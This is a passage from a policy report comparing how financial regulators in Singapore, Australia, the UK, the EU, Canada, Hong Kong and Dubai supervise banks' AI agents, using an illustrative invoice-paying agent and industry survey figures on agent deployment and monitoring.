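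| United Kingdom: general rules on accountability, resilience and trading | No | Required for trading algorithms and important services | Supplier regime | Mostly |
| European Union: digital resilience law and trading rules | No | Required for trading algorithms and critical functions | Networks that firms can cut off; supplier oversight | Yes |
| Canada: bulletin of July 2026; model-risk guideline from May 2027 | The bulletin does | Sound practices; model validation and monitoring | Mainly through operational resilience | No, advice and an expectation |
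| Hong Kong: AI circulars of 2019 and 2024 | No | Validation and human review for riskier uses | Mainly through supplier risk | No, an expectation |

### Singapore's guidelines and its plans for agents

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has gone furthest on agents. Its guidelines of 7 October 2026 apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, so a bank there cannot treat its agent as out of scope, whereas a US bank can under the model-risk guidance. MAS expects clear accountability, risk management across the AI life cycle, control of suppliers' AI, and effort in proportion to the risk, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Firms are also accountable for AI that a third party develops, operates or provides, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain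 accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) explains. If the illustrative bank had bought its invoice agent from a vendor, it would still be accountable to MAS for a wrong payment.

Firms should meet two sections of the MAS guidelines from 7 October 2027 and another two by 7 October 2028, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) reported that the November 2025 draft covered oversight, policies and systems, life-cycle controls, and staff capability, in that order. If the final version keeps that order, the life-cycle controls, which apply to individual systems, are in the group due by October 2028. An invoice agent that started work on the day MAS published the guidelines would send about 5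 million payments before that deadline.

Like other supervisory expectations, the guidelines carry no fines of their own, but MAS considers a firm's departures from them when it assesses how risky the firm is. MAS says respondents to its consultation strongly supported a principles-based approach proportionate to risk. It wants firms to benefit from AI while managing the risks.

MAS plans to consult firms in 2027 on what extra guidance they need for agents. An industry group working with MAS has already produced a handbook on AI risk that covers agents (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*). In July, MAS and financial firms also began to develop a framework of safeguards for agents (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*).

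MAS has also addressed agents that belong to a bank's customers. In November its chief, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers not to give agents their financial account login details, because safeguards are still too weak. According to *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026), MAS will develop a common "know your agent" protocol that lets customers' agents and financial institutions exchange trusted information.

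Suppose the owner of the furniture company has $60,000 in her account and wants an agent to pay her monthly rent of $2,000. If she gives it her password, its login looks ordinary to the bank, and the agent can send the whole $60,000. If a protocol let the bank check the agent's identity and authority, the bank could refuse any payment except the rent. The bank would then be applying least privilege to an agent it does not own. The protocol will work only if many banks and agent developers adopt it, which a regulator can encourage more easily than any single bank could.

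### Australia's letter on existing standards

Singapore has the more ambitious programme, but a bank already using an AI agent would probably face harder questions from the regulator in Australia today. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. In late 2025 it examined AI at a group of large firms, and in April 2026 it wrote to every firm it supervises about the weaknesses it had found. APRA (2026) does not give the number of firms examined.

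Several of the weaknesses concern agents directly. Firms had not yet adapted their systems for managing logins and access to "nonhuman actors such as AI agents". Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills to examine agents. Firms also relied on occasional sample checks, which suit a stable system better than one whose behaviour varies and changes over time. Few had continuous monitoring that could promptly detect drift or a failed control.

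Based on these findings, APRA expects firms to have controls over "agentic and autonomous workflows", an inventory of AI uses, and human involvement in high-risk decisions. Firms should assess risks before release and throughout a system's life, and monitor systems continuously in proportion to how critical their use is. APRA expects boards to oversee an AI strategy that clearly defines what triggers action when a system does not work as expected. Firms should also have a credible fallback where AI supports critical operations.

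An Australian examiner could therefore ask the example bank whether its invoice agent has its own login, who receives its alerts, and what would make the bank intervene. But APRA sets no loss limit and no maximum time for shutting an agent down. Its guidance on cascades is mainly about suppliers. It asks firms to plan for "plausible and systemic failure scenarios" and to check that they could switch to another provider. It does not discuss errors that pass from one agent to the next, so the smudged cleaning invoice could get through a bank's controls even if the bank had followed everything in the letter.

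APRA has not written new rules because its existing standards are based on principles and apply to any technology or vendor. These standards are legally binding. One on information security has applied since 2019, and one on operational risk, which covers critical operations and important suppliers, has applied since July 2025. APRA says it will take stronger supervisory action, and enforcement action where appropriate, against firms that fail to manage AI risks adequately. It is still considering whether it needs further policy.

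APRA calls its framework neutral about technology, yet it criticises firms for treating AI risk as "just another technology". Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) point out in *APRA's AI letter* that the regulator's letter contains its first published AI-specific expectations and is far from neutral in substance. The two positions are compatible if the standard states the result a firm must achieve and the letter explains what achieving it requires for a particular technology. The conduct regulator, ASIC, raised similar concerns in its own letter on 8 May, according to Sparke Helmore's *APRA's call to action on AI governance*.

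### The United Kingdom's reliance on general rules

British regulators rely most heavily on existing rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets, has said it does not plan extra rules for AI. It argues that its rules already focus on outcomes and cover many of the risks, while the technology changes quickly. Several of these rules would affect a bank that uses agents:

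- The senior managers regime makes named executives responsible for parts of the business. Regulators can fine an executive personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area.
- The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm.
- Operational resilience rules require firms to decide how much disruption to each important service would be intolerable, and to test whether they could stay within that limit.
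- The Bank of England's model-risk principles, which apply to banks with approved internal models, cover qualitative as well as quantitative outputs. An agent could therefore count as a model in London when it would not in New York.

The invoice agent pays the bank's own bills, so the Consumer Duty would not protect the furniture company, and the resilience rules would probably not treat paying those bills as an important service. A supervisor would still have someone to question under the senior managers regime. If the agent paid customers' bills, all three sets of rules could apply without anyone having to prove it was an AI agent.

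Trading firms face much more exact duties. The EU adopted detailed rules on algorithmic trading in 2017, and the UK kept them when it left. A firm must test an algorithm before using it, release it cautiously with set limits, and monitor its trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event. It must also be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at once. The rules cover any algorithm that decides details of an order, such as its timing or price, with little or no human involvement. They would therefore cover an AI agent that trades this way, but no equivalent rule covers an agent that sends 1,250 supplier payments an hour.

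The trading rules support having a few fixed requirements, since the duty to be able to cancel every order has lasted from simple trading programs to language models. A similar duty for payments could at least cover those still queued and set a time for cutting off the agent's access.

In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury of exposing the public and the financial system to "potentially serious harm". Maddock-Jones's *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets* also reported the complaint that firms had "little practical clarity". The committee published all three bodies' replies on 16 April (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

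Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected the committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), she said the Bank was working with foreign counterparts on how agents might affect trading, with a focus on herding. This answers the charge of inactivity better than the complaint about clarity, because a simulation may show that agents sell together, but an executive would still not know what "reasonable steps" to take with an invoice agent.

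In a report for the FCA published on 6 July, Sheldon Mills predicts that people will increasingly delegate financial tasks to AI that acts for them within agreed limits, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*. CIO Dive reported that the FCA will adapt its regulatory framework to supervise such systems better, so Britain's reliance on existing rules may change.

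The Bank of England now treats AI agents as a concern for financial stability. In the *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee observed that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. It also warned that shared technologies and providers are deepening the connections between firms. The committee considered what might happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information or to one another, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). A rule for one firm would miss such cascades, but a stability report does not oblige firms to act on them.

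### The European Union's resilience law

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers almost every kind of financial firm, and firms that break it can face penalties. It does not mention AI agents, but it applies to a firm's information technology in general, so it covers the systems an agent runs on and those it uses.

DORA requires most firms to test the systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year. Larger firms selected by their supervisors must also let testers imitate real attackers, normally every three years. Firms need ways to detect unusual activity, and plans for recovery and for leaving important suppliers. The law also addresses one kind of cascade by requiring firms to design their network connections so that they can cut or divide them instantly to prevent contagion.

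These duties would help if an attacker took over the example invoice agent, because the bank would have to be able to isolate the affected systems. They would help less if the agent misjudged an amendment. A resilience test could show that the payment system recovers within an hour even if the agent kept paying forged invoices throughout the test. The bank may not have to test this agent every year, because it can keep serving its customers while its suppliers wait for payment.

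National and European supervisors have mostly explained how existing law applies to AI instead of adding new rules. The Financial Stability Board cites January 2026 guidance from BaFin, the German regulator, on technology risks when financial firms use AI. The guidance explains how to meet DORA and is not itself binding. The European Banking Authority compared the AI Act with banking law in November 2025 and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, included machine learning in its 2025 guide to internal models. That guide covers the models banks use to calculate how much capital they need, so it barely addresses agents that take actions.

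### Canada and Hong Kong

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) explicitly addresses AI agents, but in advice rather than a rule. Its July bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sets out sound practices for managing the technology's risks. OSFI believes these technologies amplify the speed, scale and automation of cyber and operational risks and challenge existing ways of managing them. In April, OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the most advanced models can find and exploit software flaws at machine speed, which leaves firms much less time to respond.

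OSFI's model-risk guideline will probably matter more. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions, and its definition of a model includes AI methods. Canada and the United States have therefore made opposite choices about similar guidance within a year of each other. Canadian banks will have to consider how to validate their agents as models.

OSFI told Reuters that it takes a technology-neutral approach and that "our focus is not the technology itself" but how institutions govern and manage its risks. According to the story carried by GDN Online, OSFI posted the July bulletin shortly after Reuters sent it questions about its response to Anthropic's Mythos model, though it had presumably begun writing the bulletin before the questions arrived.

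Hong Kong's main texts on AI predate the wide use of agents. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises banks, issued general principles on AI in 2019 and guidance on generative AI and consumer protection in 2024. In November 2024 the securities regulator set expectations for brokers and fund managers that use generative language models. It treats investment advice and research as high-risk uses, for which firms should validate the model and have a person check the output. A firm that used an agent to research shares for customers would meet these expectations only if a person reviewed the agent's work, but the expectations were not designed for agents that also place orders.

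The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) has put more effort into supervised experiments. Banks can try out generative AI in a "sandbox", a controlled setting where they get regulatory feedback and technical help. In October 2025 the HKMA published practical lessons from these trials, and in 2026 Hong Kong's regulators extended the scheme to other financial services. Trials of agents could give the regulator evidence for a later rule, though it would cover only firms that volunteer.

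### Supervising the suppliers

A bank can meet all these expectations and still depend on a company that its supervisor cannot inspect. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and FCA, firms reported that third parties provided 39% of their AI systems and 53% of those they considered highly material. The 53% was up from 35% two years earlier, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Only 24% said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026).

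APRA found similar problems in Australia. Some firms depended heavily on a single provider for several uses of AI, and few had tested a plan for replacing it. Contracts rarely covered matters such as changes to the model or the right to audit it. APRA expects firms to map the whole supply chain, including their suppliers' suppliers. Banks with little bargaining power may struggle to do this.

The EU and UK have moved to supervise some of financial firms' technology suppliers directly. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and markets, designate critical technology providers. They named 19 in November 2025, including the largest cloud companies. One authority leads the oversight of each provider and can inspect the provider, request information and recommend changes.

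A provider that refuses to cooperate with an inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a company with €100 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million in total. The authorities cannot impose this penalty just because a provider rejects a recommendation, but as a last resort, national supervisors can tell financial firms to stop using the provider.

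Several of the 19 companies host or sell language models, but none is mainly a model developer. If the bank in the example accessed its agent's model through a designated cloud company, the overseer could ask how that company handles outages, but it would have less power to find out why the model's developer had released a version that accepts more forged invoices.

In the UK, the Treasury must designate a supplier as critical before regulators can require it to test its resilience and report incidents. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any companies. Singapore avoids this delay by holding each firm accountable for its suppliers, but that approach alone would not reveal if 40 firms had all chosen the same one.

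### The Dubai paper on authority and recovery

The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), which regulates firms in the city's international financial centre, worked with a Cambridge research initiative on its paper *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026). The paper covers developments up to 23 October. It creates no requirements and does not state DFSA policy or indicate what supervisors will ask for. Its value is in the questions it suggests about controls.

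One is whether a firm controls the outcomes it intends as well as the actions it permits. The invoice agent may be allowed to pay any supplier on file. A permissions check would then let it pay the furniture company twice for one invoice, which the bank doesn't want. Only the rule against paying an invoice twice would stop the second payment.

The DFSA also distinguishes restoring a service from "trusted recovery", which means restoring it with confidence in the identities, systems, data and transaction records behind it. Suppose the bank stops a hijacked agent at noon and restarts it at two o'clock. If the attacker changed 30 supplier accounts that morning, the agent will soon send more money to the wrong places. A regulator that measured only the length of the outage would count this as a quick recovery. A better test would also check whether the bank had finished any interrupted tasks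 and compared its records with what had actually happened.

The DFSA paper points out that defensive actions that protect one institution can amplify disruption when many institutions take them. If a payment processor reported a possible break-in and every bank disconnected from it within minutes, each bank would have acted prudently, but thousands of companies could go unpaid. DORA's requirement that firms be able to cut connections is still sensible, but supervisors should also ask firms how they would coordinate a disconnection and when they would reconnect.

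### What supervisors ask and what firms report

Some supervision happens outside published rules. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), citing six people familiar with the matter, reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that scrutiny of banks was growing on both sides of the Atlantic. Three leading US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI. They asked whether banks used technology developed in China, used agents for cyber defence, and could control increasingly autonomous systems.

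European supervisors, including the Bank of England and the ECB, were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because they feared that AI could seriously disrupt markets sooner than they had expected. An executive at a large European bank worried about major damage within six months. The story's sources were anonymous and it gives no evidence for the six-month timetable, but it shows that a bank may have to answer questions about its agents even where no rule mentions them.

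Much of this attention is on AI as a weapon rather than on banks' own agents. Yong (2026) explains in *When machines attack* that the most advanced models can carry out complex attacks with less expertise, time and money than attackers needed before. In December, Clancy (2026) reported in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* that European authorities faced calls to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on large technology companies' poor record of fixing flaws. This priority is understandable, and better recovery plans would also help after an agent's mistake. But a bank with strong defences against attackers could still fail to notice that its own agent skips delivery checks.

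The best recent figures on agents come from a Bank of England and FCA survey published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the detailed questions on agents. The table uses DIGIT's account of those 105 firms, and a firm can appear in several rows.

| Use of agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Any agents deployed | 80% |
| Agents that support people's decisions | 80% |
| Agents that act within predefined rules | 46% |
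| Agents that need a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Broadly autonomous agents | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. Even if the 105 firms had been a random sample, the true share could be from about 0.2% to 7%. At most 9% had agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to introduce them within a year. The illustrative bank, whose agent already sends 10,000 payments a day, would be well ahead of most British firms. The regulators therefore had time to write a rule for payment agents before many banks were using systems that the rule would force them to change.

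Another survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, found in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all the firms. Much of the gap between 58% and 2% probably reflects different definitions of autonomy, since an agent that acts within fixed rules may or may not be counted as autonomous. A rule that applied only to "autonomous agents" could therefore cover most firms or almost none. It would be better for regulators to define the rule's scope by actions, such as sending money without a person's approval.

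The British survey also suggests that controls have not kept up with use. Of the 105 firms, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. If 80% have agents and half do not monitor their AI continuously, at least 30% must have agents without such monitoring. Many of these agents may only summarise documents, for which an occasional check is enough. But APRA found the same weakness by examining firms directly, so it is unlikely to be due only to how British firms answered the survey.
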